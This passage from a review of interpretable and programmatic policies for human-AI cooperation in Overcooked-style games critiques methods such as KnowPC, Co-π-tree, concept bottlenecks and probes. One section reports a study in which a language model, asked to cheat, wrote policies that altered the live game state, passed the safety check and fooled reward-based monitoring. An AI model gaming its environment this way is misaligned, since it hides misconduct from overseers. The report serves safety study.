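Gu and colleagues also moved some of the dispensers, pots and counters without retraining anything. All the networks got worse, and KnowPC scored far higher than any of them. They suspect that a network with so many parameters cannot learn exact logic from rewards alone. But the program never had to learn where anything was, because the path-finder looks up the nearest dispenser each time. A network that chose among the same nine actions and used the same path-finder might also have performed well after the move. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the advantage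 comes from writing the policy as a program.

### Reading one of the programs

Gu and colleagues print a program that KnowPC found for Counter Circuit. In words, it goes like this:

```
1. holding an onion, a pot needs onions:          put it in the pot
2. empty hands, soup ready, can reach dishes:     take a dish
3. holding a dish, soup ready:                    fill the dish
4. empty hands, a pot needs onions, no soup
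   ready, can reach the onion dispenser:          take an onion
5. holding a dish, a counter is free:             put the dish down
6. empty hands, soup ready, dish on a counter:    take that dish
7. empty hands, a pot needs onions,
   onion on a counter:                            take that onion
8. holding soup, can reach the serving area:      serve it
   otherwise:                                     act at random
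```

The cook follows the first rule that fits the situation and takes the random action if none fits. The researchers describe the program as fully interpretable and single out rule 6 as a reasonable decision. But if the cook can reach the dish dispenser, rule 2 fits whenever rule 6 does, and the cook follows rule 2 because it comes first. In Counter Circuit both cooks can walk to both dispensers, so rule 6 could affect the cook's action only if the partner were blocking the way to the dish dispenser.

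Rule 7 has the same problem, because rule 2 applies first if a soup is ready and rule 4 applies first if not. The cook will therefore almost never take an onion from a counter, even though passing onions across is useful in this kitchen. Biswas and colleagues found that networks in this kitchen ignored most onions that people offered this way, and this program would too. The program also has no rule for offering an onion, so it acts at random if it is holding one when both pots are full.

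A careful reader can discover all this in a few minutes without playing a game, which nobody could do by reading a network's weights. But someone who skims the list will see rule 7 and wrongly conclude that the cook accepts onions from the counter. The redundant questions in Paleja and colleagues' trees could mislead people in the same way, and those researchers had a program to prune them. KnowPC's preference for shorter programs did not remove these two rules.

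### Predicting the partner before acting

Co-π-tree, the method introduced in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, makes the partner an explicit part of the policy. A language model, GPT-4o, writes two trees. The first predicts what the partner is doing, and the second uses that prediction to choose the AI's own action:

$$\hat{z}_t = T^{\text{pred}}(x_t), \qquad a_t = T^{\text{act}}(x_t, \hat{z}_t)$$

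Here $x_t$ is a readable description of the situation at time $t$, $\hat{z}_t$ is the partner's predicted behaviour and $a_t$ is the AI's action. $x_t$ includes what both cooks are holding, the state of each pot, the partner's last completed action and the AI's own last action. Both trees use the same six macro-actions: pick up an onion, put it in a pot, pick up a dish, fill it, deliver the soup, or put an object on a counter. For example, if a soup is ready and the first tree predicts that the partner will deliver it, the second tree can have the AI pick up an onion for the next pot.

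This gives the policy a short memory. If the partner has just picked up a dish and is still holding it, the first tree predicts that they will fill it. Someone inspecting the policy can read both the prediction and the response to it. The trees still don't record longer-term habits, such as whether this partner usually leaves onions on the counter.

The method improves the trees in ten rounds, each with the following steps:

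1. The planner, a call to the language model, writes the prediction tree and then the action tree. It sees the best trees so far, summaries of earlier successful ones and one suggestion for improvement.
2. The coder, another call, turns the trees into a Python function.
3. The executor, an ordinary program, plays the function with a training partner. It converts macro-actions into individual steps and records whether each action was possible and each prediction correct.
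4. The method accepts the new trees if they score at least as well as the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the old ones.
5. The summarizer, a third kind of call, reads the record of play for the accepted trees. It names the one branch that wasted the most time and describes how that branch should change.

With $S_k$ as the score of the new trees in round $k$ and $S^{\star}_{k-1}$ as the best score before that round, the rule in step 4 is

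$$T^{\star}_k = \begin{cases} T_k & \text{if } S_k \ge S^{\star}_{k-1} \\ T^{\star}_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After a round without improvement, the planner and coder use a higher temperature. This setting makes a language model's output more varied, so they are more likely to produce something different.

The final policy is plain Python and needs no language model during play. The summarizer's task is also easier than diagnosing a network, because it can trace every action to a specific branch. The rule in step 4 is the weak point because scores vary from game to game, so a mediocre tree can score well by luck and a better tree can then fail to match that score.

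### One repair, from 160.0 to 186.7

The researchers print the trees from one run before and after repair. The AI cooked in Cramped Room with a behaviour clone of human players, and its average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7. They list three changes to the trees:

- When the AI had empty hands and a soup was ready, the original tree always sent it for a dish. The new tree does so only if no pot still needs onions, and otherwise sends it for an onion.
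- When the AI is holding a dish and no soup is ready, the new tree tells it to put the dish down if a pot is cooking, and to pick up an onion if all pots are idle.
- When the partner has empty hands and no recent action gives a clue, the original tree always predicted that they would fetch an onion. The new tree predicts a dish if a soup is ready and no pot needs onions.

These descriptions are easy to understand, and a change to a network's weights would be hard to describe so clearly. However, Cramped Room has only one pot, so when a soup is ready, there is no other pot that could need onions. The first change therefore makes no difference in this kitchen, even though the researchers' account of the improvement begins with it.

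The second change contains an illegal move. A cook can hold only one object, so an AI with a dish in its hands can't pick up an onion. The summarizer's instructions give this as an example of a change it must never propose. The Python function may behave sensibly anyway, because the coder is allowed to add a check that replaces illegal actions. In that case the function no longer exactly matches the readable tree, and an inspector would need to read the code as well.

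The improvement presumably came from the third change, the legal part of the second, some other difference between the two trees, or luck. Each soup earns 20 points, so an average of 186.7 could come from as few as three games. To find out which change helped, the researchers could have made one change at a time and played many more games, which the format would have made easy.

The published repair is good evidence that people can inspect these policies, since readers can see the faults in the code. It is weaker evidence that a language model can diagnose those faults, because the accept-or-revert rule depends only on the score and will accept a useless or faulty branch as long as the score doesn't fall.

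### How much better than the best alternative

Co-π-tree's headline result is an average reward 35.4% higher than the average of eight baselines, including self-play and the behaviour clone, which usually score low with unfamiliar partners. Its average across all settings is only 6.4% higher than that of CausalPlan, the best baseline overall. CausalPlan and ProAgent are the only two baselines that query a language model before every action.

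The next table compares Co-π-tree with the best baseline in each layout. The two players start in different places, so each method was tested in both roles. The partners were agents from other methods and had not been used in writing the trees.

| Layout and role | Co-π-tree | Best baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, player 0 | 182.3 | 175.8 (Fictitious Co-Play) | +3.7% |
| Cramped Room, player 1 | 180.1 | 170.3 (Fictitious Co-Play) | +5.8% |
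| Coordination Ring, player 0 | 165.9 | 155.7 (CausalPlan) | +6.6% |
| Coordination Ring, player 1 | 162.1 | 152.0 (CausalPlan) | +6.6% |
| Counter Circuit, player 0 | 117.8 | 108.8 (CausalPlan) | +8.3% |
| Counter Circuit, player 1 | 116.0 | 106.0 (ProAgent) | +9.4% |
| Asymmetric Advantages, player 0 | 274.6 | 256.7 (ProAgent) | +7.0% |
| Asymmetric Advantages, player 1 | 239.1 | 228.6 (CausalPlan) | +4.6% |
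| Forced Coordination, player 0 | 62.7 | 64.3 (CausalPlan) | −2.5% |
| Forced Coordination, player 1 | 35.6 | 61.3 (population training) | −41.9% |

In the eight settings where Co-π-tree leads, it does so by 6.5 to 17.9 points. Each lead is smaller than the standard deviation of Co-π-tree's scores, so no single lead is convincing, although it is encouraging that there are eight of them.

Co-π-tree's advantage over trained networks alone is larger in some kitchens. It scored 34% to 39% more than the best network in Counter Circuit and 26% to 46% more in Asymmetric Advantages. As with KnowPC, part of this advantage may come from the macro-actions and the hand-written executor, which handle movement so that the policy doesn't have to learn it.

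Refinement raised the score by 12 to 19 points everywhere except Forced Coordination. Without it, the trees would have trailed the best baseline in seven of the eight settings where they now lead. The value of predicting the partner is less clear. In one variant, the language model wrote the prediction tree, but the action tree did not use that tree's predictions. With AI partners, this variant scored higher than the full method in six of the ten settings. The researchers suggest that the predictions are less useful when the partner's behaviour is hard to interpret.

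Compared with the average of ProAgent and CausalPlan, Co-π-tree made 77.7% fewer language-model queries in one complete run and took 97.1% less time per decision. The query count includes the queries used to write the trees, so the saving grows when the trees are reused. These savings are not an advantage over trained networks, which don't query a language model.

### Mismatched habits in Forced Coordination

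In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and serving area, so they have to pass everything across a counter. As player 1, Co-π-tree earned the equivalent of fewer than two soups a game. The researchers think the trees had adapted to the habits of their one training partner, such as when that partner left an onion or a dish on the counter. With a partner who has different habits, the same branch still produces a legal action, but at the wrong time.

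The refinement results fit this explanation. Trees that never went through the repair loop averaged 66.8 and 35.8 in the two roles, slightly more than the refined trees. Refining the trees with one partner apparently did not improve their performance with the others. The researchers do not report a direct test of the explanation, such as pairing the same trees with two partners that differ only in when they put things on the counter.

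They describe this as a limit on how well conventions match, not a failure of the tree format. This seems right, because even the perfectly readable policies in the lever game could clash. Reading the tree can't help a simulated partner whose habits are fixed, but it could help a person who is willing to change, because it would show them when the AI expects an onion.

### What the volunteers played with

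The Co-π-tree researchers also recruited 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30 from a local university. Nearly all were new to Overcooked, so everyone played at least five practice rounds. The volunteers then played two games with each AI, one in each role, in random order.

The published results cover three partners: full Co-π-tree, the variant whose action tree doesn't use the prediction, and a variant with no prediction. The full method had the highest average reward in all five layouts, and most of the differences were statistically significant. This supports the idea that predictions help more with people than with AI partners. But the comparison doesn't show whether people do better with a readable program than with a neural network, because none of the partners was a network. The researchers left out ProAgent because it responded too slowly for real-time play, and the behaviour clone because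 it was only meant to stand in for a person.

The researchers measured reward but did not ask volunteers to predict the AI's next action or explain what it was doing. The results therefore don't show whether anyone understood the policy, or whether understanding it would have helped.

### Programs that other agents can read

If the partner is also a program, an AI can read its code and adapt to the partner before they play. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They point out that network weights are poorly suited to this, because a network may have millions of them and reordering its internal units rearranges the weights without changing its behaviour.

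In their method, the language model receives the source code of one player's policy and writes a policy for the other player. The researchers run the two together and return any error messages and the scores to the model, which revises the code. After several revisions, the players swap roles. The method returns the pair of programs with the highest joint score.

Their first tests used games with a single move, in which both players receive the same payoff. In the climbing game, one player chooses a row and the other a column:

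$$\begin{pmatrix} 11 & -30 & 0 \\ -30 & 7 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best outcome is 11 points each, but a player who tries for it loses 30 if the other picks the second option. The programs reached the best outcome immediately, probably because the language model looked at the payoffs and not because it read the partner's code. Replying to the partner's code can leave both players with 7 points each, because the best reply to a partner who always picks the second option is also the second option, and then neither player has any reason to switch.

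The penalty game is a better test. The players score 10 if one picks the first option and the other picks the third, and they are penalised if both pick the first or both pick the third. Two arrangements are equally good, so the players have to agree on who picks which option. A player who can read the other's program picks the opposite option, and the method found an optimal arrangement after one update.

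In a harder game, two agents had to walk to pieces of food on a grid and lift each one together. Some games came close to the best score the researchers had seen, but the average was unstable and fell in later rounds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models to read other players' code in this way.

Each program is written for one particular partner, so this is a different task from zero-shot coordination. The method also cannot be used directly with people, because they have no source code to read. A person could instead read the AI's program and adapt to it, but they would need enough time and would have to understand it correctly.

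### Judging whether a program depends on a convention

Language models that can't read each other's code often write programs that rely on arbitrary conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write policies for small cooperative games, each designed to isolate one difficulty. They told the models that their programs would play with independently written ones. The programs still scored much higher with their intended partners than with other programs, even when the same model had written both.

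One of the games was the pet game described earlier, in which Alice can signal with a light bulb or pay 5 points to let Bob see the pet. The models' responses identified paying as the safe option but treated the cost as a drawback. Many models instead ordered the animals and the light settings and matched them by position, but they used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Hayler and colleagues note that even alphabetical order is unreliable because it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

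Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Programs encoding these two choices would both be short and clear, but they would fail to coordinate with each other.

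To reduce such failures, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of principles that independent developers agree on in advance. Under their hand-written version, the model should avoid a policy if another signalling code would work just as well, or if two players could swap roles without affecting the game. When policies were written as programs, adding this text to the prompt helped in only two games, the pet game and the red arrow game.

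A language model then searched for a better definition. The new definition favours actions that remain sensible under several interpretations by the partner and rejects actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. During this search, one model wrote a program without seeing the definition, and a critic judged the program against the definition, then revised or rejected the program. Keeping the definition from the writer led to more varied programs.

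The critic can do this because the convention is written in the code. A line that turns the light on for a cat is easy to spot, and the critic can check whether the opposite line would work equally well. So far, adding the new definition to other models' prompts has raised scores only modestly for programs written by different models, and has not raised them for programs written independently by the same model. The hand-written definition could also make agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have established a convention during play.

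These results look worse than those of Chirra and colleagues, whose program-writing agents had the best cross-play scores in Overcooked V2. Differences between the games may explain much of the gap. In Overcooked, a program can often predict a partner's next action from what the partner is holding, but the pet game offers no such clue.

### Programs that change the game they are playing

A network in these games can only output an action, but a generated program may be able to do more, depending on what the surrounding software allows. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write Python policies for two games in which ten agents collect apples. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only if the river is clean enough. An agent that cleans it loses a point, but everyone benefits.

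In the main experiment, some models received only the average reward as feedback between attempts, while others also received measures such as how equally the agents shared the rewards. In Cleanup, the extra measures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 points per step for the whole group. Gallego found no evidence that programs cheated in these runs.

Separately, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it wrote five programs that did. Each policy received the live game object so that it could read the positions of agents and apples. The safety check blocked access to files and the network, but it could not distinguish code that read a value from code that changed it. One program moved its agent directly onto apples. Others disabled rivals, removed the pollution or created new apples at every step. All five passed the safety check and a short trial run.

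With nine partners that walked to the nearest apple, moving directly onto apples raised the cheating agent's score from 17 to 34, and disabling rivals raised it to 103. With better partners, the first trick raised the score from 104 to 1,000. The largest increase from any attack was 59-fold. Gallego also reports that the attacks improved the social measures, so someone monitoring only the reward and those measures could mistake cheating for good cooperation.

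This shows that writing a policy as code doesn't make it safe, though it doesn't show that models cheat without being asked. A person would probably notice a line in a short program that changes an agent's position, but giving the policy a copy of the game state is more reliable, because changes to the copy don't affect the real game.

Reading a program can also reveal less dramatic problems. One of Gallego's programs for Cleanup assigns cleaning by agent number. Agent 0 starts when pollution exceeds 15%, agent 5 at 20%, agent 1 at 40% and agent 6 at 45%. The other six never clean. If a person who didn't know this replaced agent 0, the river would get dirtier before anyone started cleaning. The experiment did not test this kind of situation, because all ten agents ran the same program. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a follow-up, likewise describes cooperation in this set-up as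 the result of optimising all the agents together.

### Whether generated code stays readable

Programs for larger tasks can become too long or tangled for anyone to follow. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose an automatic test of readability. One language model reads a program and explains it in ordinary language. A second model sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. If the two programs behave alike, the original gets a high score:

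$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\ \mathcal{L}_r(\mathcal{L}_e(\pi))\big)$$

$\Pi$ is a set of $n$ programs. The model $\mathcal{L}_e$ explains each program, the model $\mathcal{L}_r$ rebuilds it from the explanation, and $B$ measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave. The explanation must not use technical jargon or go through the code line by line, since $\mathcal{L}_e$ could then describe even a network by listing its weights. A third model checks for jargon. For each program, $\mathcal{L}_r$ makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

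Bashir and colleagues first used ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting, along with deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, taken from winning entries in a contest for obscure code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs correctly and none of the obscure ones. The researchers then turned to policies for a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They made these harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original:

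| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by a search program | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

A randomly chosen policy from the same search agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions. So after the researchers added 23 useless lines to the searched policies, the explanation was no better a guide to the original's actions than a different policy would have been. The second model did much worse when it had to write a policy without an explanation. This control addresses the concern that the second model might ignore the explanation and rely on its own knowledge. Anyone who used the test for Overcooked would need to repeat the control, because a current language model could write a reasonable policy for the game without an explanation.

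The test assumes that if a language model can explain a program, people can read it. Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may have more knowledge of the game than the intended reader, and they say user studies should remain the standard. Scores will probably also rise as language models improve, even if people find the programs no easier to read. The researchers advise against using the score as a training target, since this could encourage explanations that convey the program in a form people can't understand.

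A matching program also doesn't prove that the explanation gave the right reasons. In the paper's main example, the original policy gave top priority to training workers, but the rebuilt one did not. They behaved the same only because the player couldn't afford anything else at the start of the game. KnowPC's cook could cause a similar misunderstanding. A plain description of its eight rules in order would be enough to rebuild it perfectly, but a person who read it might still put onions on the counter and wait for the cook to take them.

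## Explanations of policies that remain neural networks

Many strong partners are still neural networks, and some researchers try to explain these networks rather than replace them. They summarise what a team of agents did, make the network estimate named facts before it acts, analyse its internal numbers, or have a language model state its reasons. People can misread a program, but the program is the policy itself, whereas any of these accounts could be wrong about the network. Rudin distrusts them for this reason, and their value depends heavily on how researchers check them.

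### Summaries of what a team did

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which every agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. In its main example, a human operator wants to know which search-and-rescue robots do which tasks and in what order, but each robot records only its own tasks and the robots share no clock. The same group's earlier paper, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), dealt with the easier case of one central policy that controls every robot.

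The new method builds a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows which tasks came before which others, from one simulated run:

1. List the tasks that each robot completed, in order.
2. Make one node for each task and write on it the names of all the robots that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the one that the same robot completed next.
4. Delete any arrow that the remaining arrows already imply.

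Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle and then helps rescue a victim. Robot 2 puts out a fire and then joins the same rescue, and robot 3 only checks the stairs. The diagram has arrows from the obstacle and the fire to the rescue. No path connects the obstacle and the fire, so either could have been dealt with first, and robot 3 could have checked the stairs at any point.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram never puts a robot's tasks in the wrong order and that each robot's full list of tasks appears along some path. The proof covers only the run that produced the diagram, and the robots may act differently in another run. With nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the "most frequent" plan would have described only one run.

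In that setting the diagrams averaged 8 nodes, while a baseline adapted from a single-agent method needed 534. This gap overstates the diagrams' advantage, because each diagram covers one run and the baseline's graphs cover all 100.

The better evidence comes from a study with 20 participants. Each answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, six using the new summaries and six using the baseline. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, each as a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules. On average, participants answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries (71%) and 3.1 with the baseline (52%), a statistically significant difference. They rated the new summaries as slightly more complete but not significantly better in any other way.

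The baseline shows each robot's most likely sequence of tasks separately, so the sequences may not fit together into a plan that the team often follows. For example, two robots might each usually go to the fire, but rarely both in the same run.

### Answers to "when", "why not" and "what"

Boggess and colleagues' program also answers questions about particular tasks, such as "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" It collects diagrams from many runs and marks the points where those robots made the rescue. It then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify true-or-false formulas, to find a short condition that separates these points from the others. If the diagrams don't fix the order of the rescue and another task, the program treats that task as a possible condition. In the example above, the answer might be that someone must clear the obstacle and put out the fire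 first, and that someone may need to check the stairs.

For a "why not" question, the user describes a situation in which the robots did not do the task. The program compares that situation with successful runs and reports what was missing. For a "what" question, the program lists the tasks that come directly after a given one. It also lists tasks with no fixed order as ones that may follow.

The word "must" in these answers is stronger than the evidence for it. If robot 1 always clears the obstacle first because it happens to start nearby, the program could report this as a requirement, even if the rescue was possible without it. The word "may" can also appear too often to be useful. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

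The second study had 21 participants and used a rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered two questions of each type with the new explanations and two with a baseline. They did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types, with effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". An effect size here is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between people, so values this large mean that nearly everyone did better with the new explanations. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

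Part of this difference follows from how the study was set up. In one question printed in the longer preprint, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants have to select every task that could come next after robot 2 checks the stairs. The explanation already contains the answer, because it lists two tasks that will come next and a third that may. The baseline lists only the tasks that are certain to come next, so someone who trusted it would leave out the third.

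The study therefore shows that people can read these explanations and apply them to simple cases. It wasn't designed to test whether the explanations describe the robots accurately. In both studies, people answered an online survey and never played or worked with the agents, so the results also can't show whether the explanations would make anyone a better teammate.

### Making the network decide through named concepts

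Summaries leave the network as it is. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation, instead builds networks with a part that people can read and change. The first half of the network turns an observation $o_i$ into estimates $\hat{c}_i$ of concepts that the designer has chosen. The second half sees only these estimates and picks the action:

$$\hat{c}_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\,\cdot \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

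In a cooking game much like Overcooked-AI, the concepts include where each cook is, which way it faces, whether it holds a tomato, a dish or a soup, and how far the pot has cooked. During training, the simulator supplies the true values, and the network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $L_C$ measures the errors in the concept estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how much those errors count. With $\lambda$ up to 0.5, the agents scored about as well as ordinary networks of the same design. Above 0.75 their scores fell, and at 5 or more they dropped to zero in every environment but the easiest, because the network learned to describe the kitchen and not to cook.

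Grupen tests whether the agents use the concepts by overwriting one or more estimates with a fixed value during play and measuring how much reward the team loses. If a cook plays equally well when all its estimates about its teammate are wrong, it wasn't using them.

Grupen tried this in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, so cooks can either share the work or ignore each other. In one trained team, one cook fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and soup. Overwriting their beliefs about each other made the reward collapse. In another team, each cook worked alone on its own side, and the same change made no difference. In a divided kitchen, where the cooks have to pass items across a counter, the reward fell almost to zero for every team. Biswas and colleagues detect a lack of cooperation by counting the objects that cooks pass to each other. Grupen's test can also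 detect a cook that responds to its teammate without exchanging anything.

Grupen also overwrote one belief at a time. For the team that shared the work, the only belief about the teammate that affected the reward was which way the teammate was facing. To check whether the network was just confused by an unusual value, Grupen repeated the test with values that the cook often produced in normal play, and the reward still fell. When Grupen trained new cooks without a concept for direction, they came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

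These cooks had learned to coordinate through a single cue. A person who turned to look at something else might disrupt them without knowing why, though Grupen did not test the cooks with people. An ordinary network could have the same weakness, and its developers could not easily find it.

Grupen also looks for idle agents by overwriting a cook's estimates about itself, including its position. This should reduce the team's reward if the cook is doing useful work. The loss was large when both cooks contributed, small when only one was productive but they shared a workspace, and zero when one cook never moved.

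The same approach can reveal players' roles. In a game of capture the flag, one player on the red team depended on its beliefs about itself, its own flag and one opponent, while the other depended on its beliefs about both flags and all the players. Grupen inferred that the first was a defender and the second an attacker, and recordings of the game confirmed this.

### When an intervention misleads

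In Clean Up, the game in which agents must keep a river clean so that apples grow, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together when Grupen overwrote various beliefs, which looked like coordination. To check, Grupen compared the effects of all the interventions with one another, using a regression that keeps only a few strong links. Grupen found no link between what agents 1 and 2 believed about each other. Instead, overwriting agent 1's belief about where the nearest pollution was had nearly the same effects as overwriting its belief about which way agent 4 was facing.

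Agent 4 was cleaning the river, and agent 1 used these two beliefs to decide when to collect the apples that grew in the area agent 4 had left. When either belief was overwritten, agent 1 went the wrong way and collided with agent 2, so both lost reward. The regression identified the right beliefs, but it only measures whether interventions have similar effects, so someone still had to watch the game to work out what had happened.

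In the simpler tests, a loss of reward shows that a cook used a belief about its teammate, but the cook might have used it only to avoid collisions. The absence of a loss doesn't prove that the cooks work independently, because a cook can respond to its partner by watching the pots and counters, as KnowPC's programs do. Two cooks could also learn fixed jobs in training and keep to them without watching each other. Grupen's test would classify them as independent, although neither could make soup alone.

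The network might also encode extra information in the exact values of its estimates, a problem known as concept leakage. To test for this, Grupen replaced all the estimates with the true values, which should have reduced the agents' reward sharply if they relied heavily on the extra information. Their reward fell only slightly, so there is probably some leakage, but not much. However, this test used the Clean Up agents, while the most detailed findings about coordination come from the cooking game.

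Even without leakage, the second half of the policy is a neural network. An inspector can see the cook's beliefs and find out which ones matter, but can't determine the cook's next action just by reading them.

### Where the concepts come from

Someone has to choose the concepts, and training needs their true values. These values are easy to get in a simulator and much harder to get in a real kitchen, especially for concepts such as what a person intends to do. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an expert can correct a wrong estimate while the system is running, and that correct values partly made up for the errors that appeared when policies moved from simulation to the real world. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses concepts to help divide the credit for a team's reward among its members,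 and users can also change the concepts after training.

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the network learn its own concepts. Each agent has a fixed number of slots, one per concept, and the network estimates the probability that each concept is present. A separate decoder has to reconstruct the agent's observation from the slots, so that they keep some connection to what the agent observes. The method performed competitively in simulated StarCraft battles and food-gathering games.

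The method needs no labels in advance, but someone must later work out what each slot means, so much of the original problem of interpreting the policy remains. The method also seems hard to use with a human partner, because it weights each slot using a summary of the slots of every agent on the team, and a person has no slots.

### What a network remembers about its partner

Other researchers analyse ordinary networks after training. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network learns how good its partner is at different jobs without being explicitly trained to. They trained a recurrent network, which has a memory, to play Overcooked-AI with partners that were fast or slow at preparing ingredients and fast or slow at serving soup. At every step, the network could also choose which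 of the two jobs its partner did.

The researchers then recorded the network's memory in games with 46 partners and trained a linear probe on the recordings. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,\left(W\bar{h}_t + b\right)_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the network's memory up to time $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the probe's estimate of the partner's speed in one job. The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ on 80% of the data and test the probe on the rest. The probe is too simple to do much calculation of its own, so if its estimates are accurate, the memory must already contain the information in an accessible form.

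At the start of a game, the probe did no better than one trained on random data, but it improved as the network observed more of its partner. It worked best on networks that had trained with many partners and could choose those partners' jobs. It did much worse on networks that had trained with the same variety of partners but had no control over them, worse even than on networks that had trained with only one partner.

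The network's behaviour is consistent with this. Partners spent more time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, soup production dropped, then recovered as the network changed the partner's job. In a separate experiment, networks that could not see their partner still delivered 9.43 soups a game after varied training, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for networks without memory.

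A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The network also computes its instruction to its partner from this memory, so the probe may partly be reading that instruction. The recovery after the swap could come from a simple rule such as "if soup stops arriving, change the partner's job", which requires no estimate of anyone's speed.

Changing the memory would be a stronger test. Activation patching could copy the memory from a game with a fast server into a game with a slow one, to see whether the network then gives its partner the wrong job. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related future experiment, in which the network starts a new game with its memory of the same partner from an earlier game.

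There is also reason to expect weaker results with people. The networks learned most about partners they could command, but a person in a shared kitchen chooses their own job, which is closer to the condition in which the probe performed worst.

Zhang and colleagues, who vary both the kitchens and the partners in training, can see more directly what their agent expects. The agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers infer the partner's expected move from the change in the partner's position. Anyone can then compare the prediction with what happened. But even an accurate prediction might not affect the action the agent chooses.

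### Attention maps and feature-finding

Attention maps are an older way to examine a network. Many networks calculate weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer, and researchers can display these weights as a heatmap. *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023) does this for eight agents that collect objects on a grid. Each agent earns points only for certain objects in certain regions, so the best action for the same view can differ by location. The researchers designed the network so that an agent's heatmap over nearby squares could change with the agent's position on the whole grid, and they interpret the maps as evidence that the agents learned when to coordinate.

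A heatmap shows where the network took information from, but not what the agent would have done if that information had been different. If the heatmap for a cook highlights its partner, the cook might be about to help, or it might only be avoiding a collision. Grupen's interventions are more informative because they change the information and measure the result.

Poupart and colleagues argue for analysing trained networks directly and list many other uses for this analysis. Researchers could group agents by comparing their internal activity, look for shared meanings in the messages agents invent, adjust a network's activity to make it more cooperative, or remove a dangerous behaviour without retraining. The paper describes these uses as speculative, and much of the evidence it cites comes from image classifiers, language models and single agents such as chess programs.

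Sparse autoencoders, one of the methods they recommend, have had some success in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the situations in which it is active. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to an agent that has to discover a hidden rule about which shape goes in which bucket. Some features matched specific actions under specific rules. But the agent was small, it played alone, and there were only two possible rules, so the researchers knew what to look for.

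*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such features to study how teams of language-model agents change during training. It also reviews evidence that simpler methods can match or beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, and that randomised versions can get similar scores on automated tests of how interpretable the features are. A convincing name for a feature is therefore weak evidence on its own. For a cooking partner, a better test would be to switch off a feature called "partner needs a dish" and see whether the agent stops bringing dishes.

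### Partners that state their reasons

A partner that runs on a language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences. The best-known example in Overcooked-AI is the system that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, built around a language model that they did not train any further. For each decision it does the following:

1. A program describes the kitchen in words, including what each player is holding and what is in the pots.
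2. The language model writes an analysis of the scene, guesses what its teammate intends to do, and then names a skill to carry out, such as filling a dish with soup.
3. A checking step tests whether the skill is possible. If it isn't, the model works out which condition failed and plans again.
4. A controller turns the skill into individual moves.
5. After the teammate acts, the system compares the guess with what the teammate did and corrects its record.

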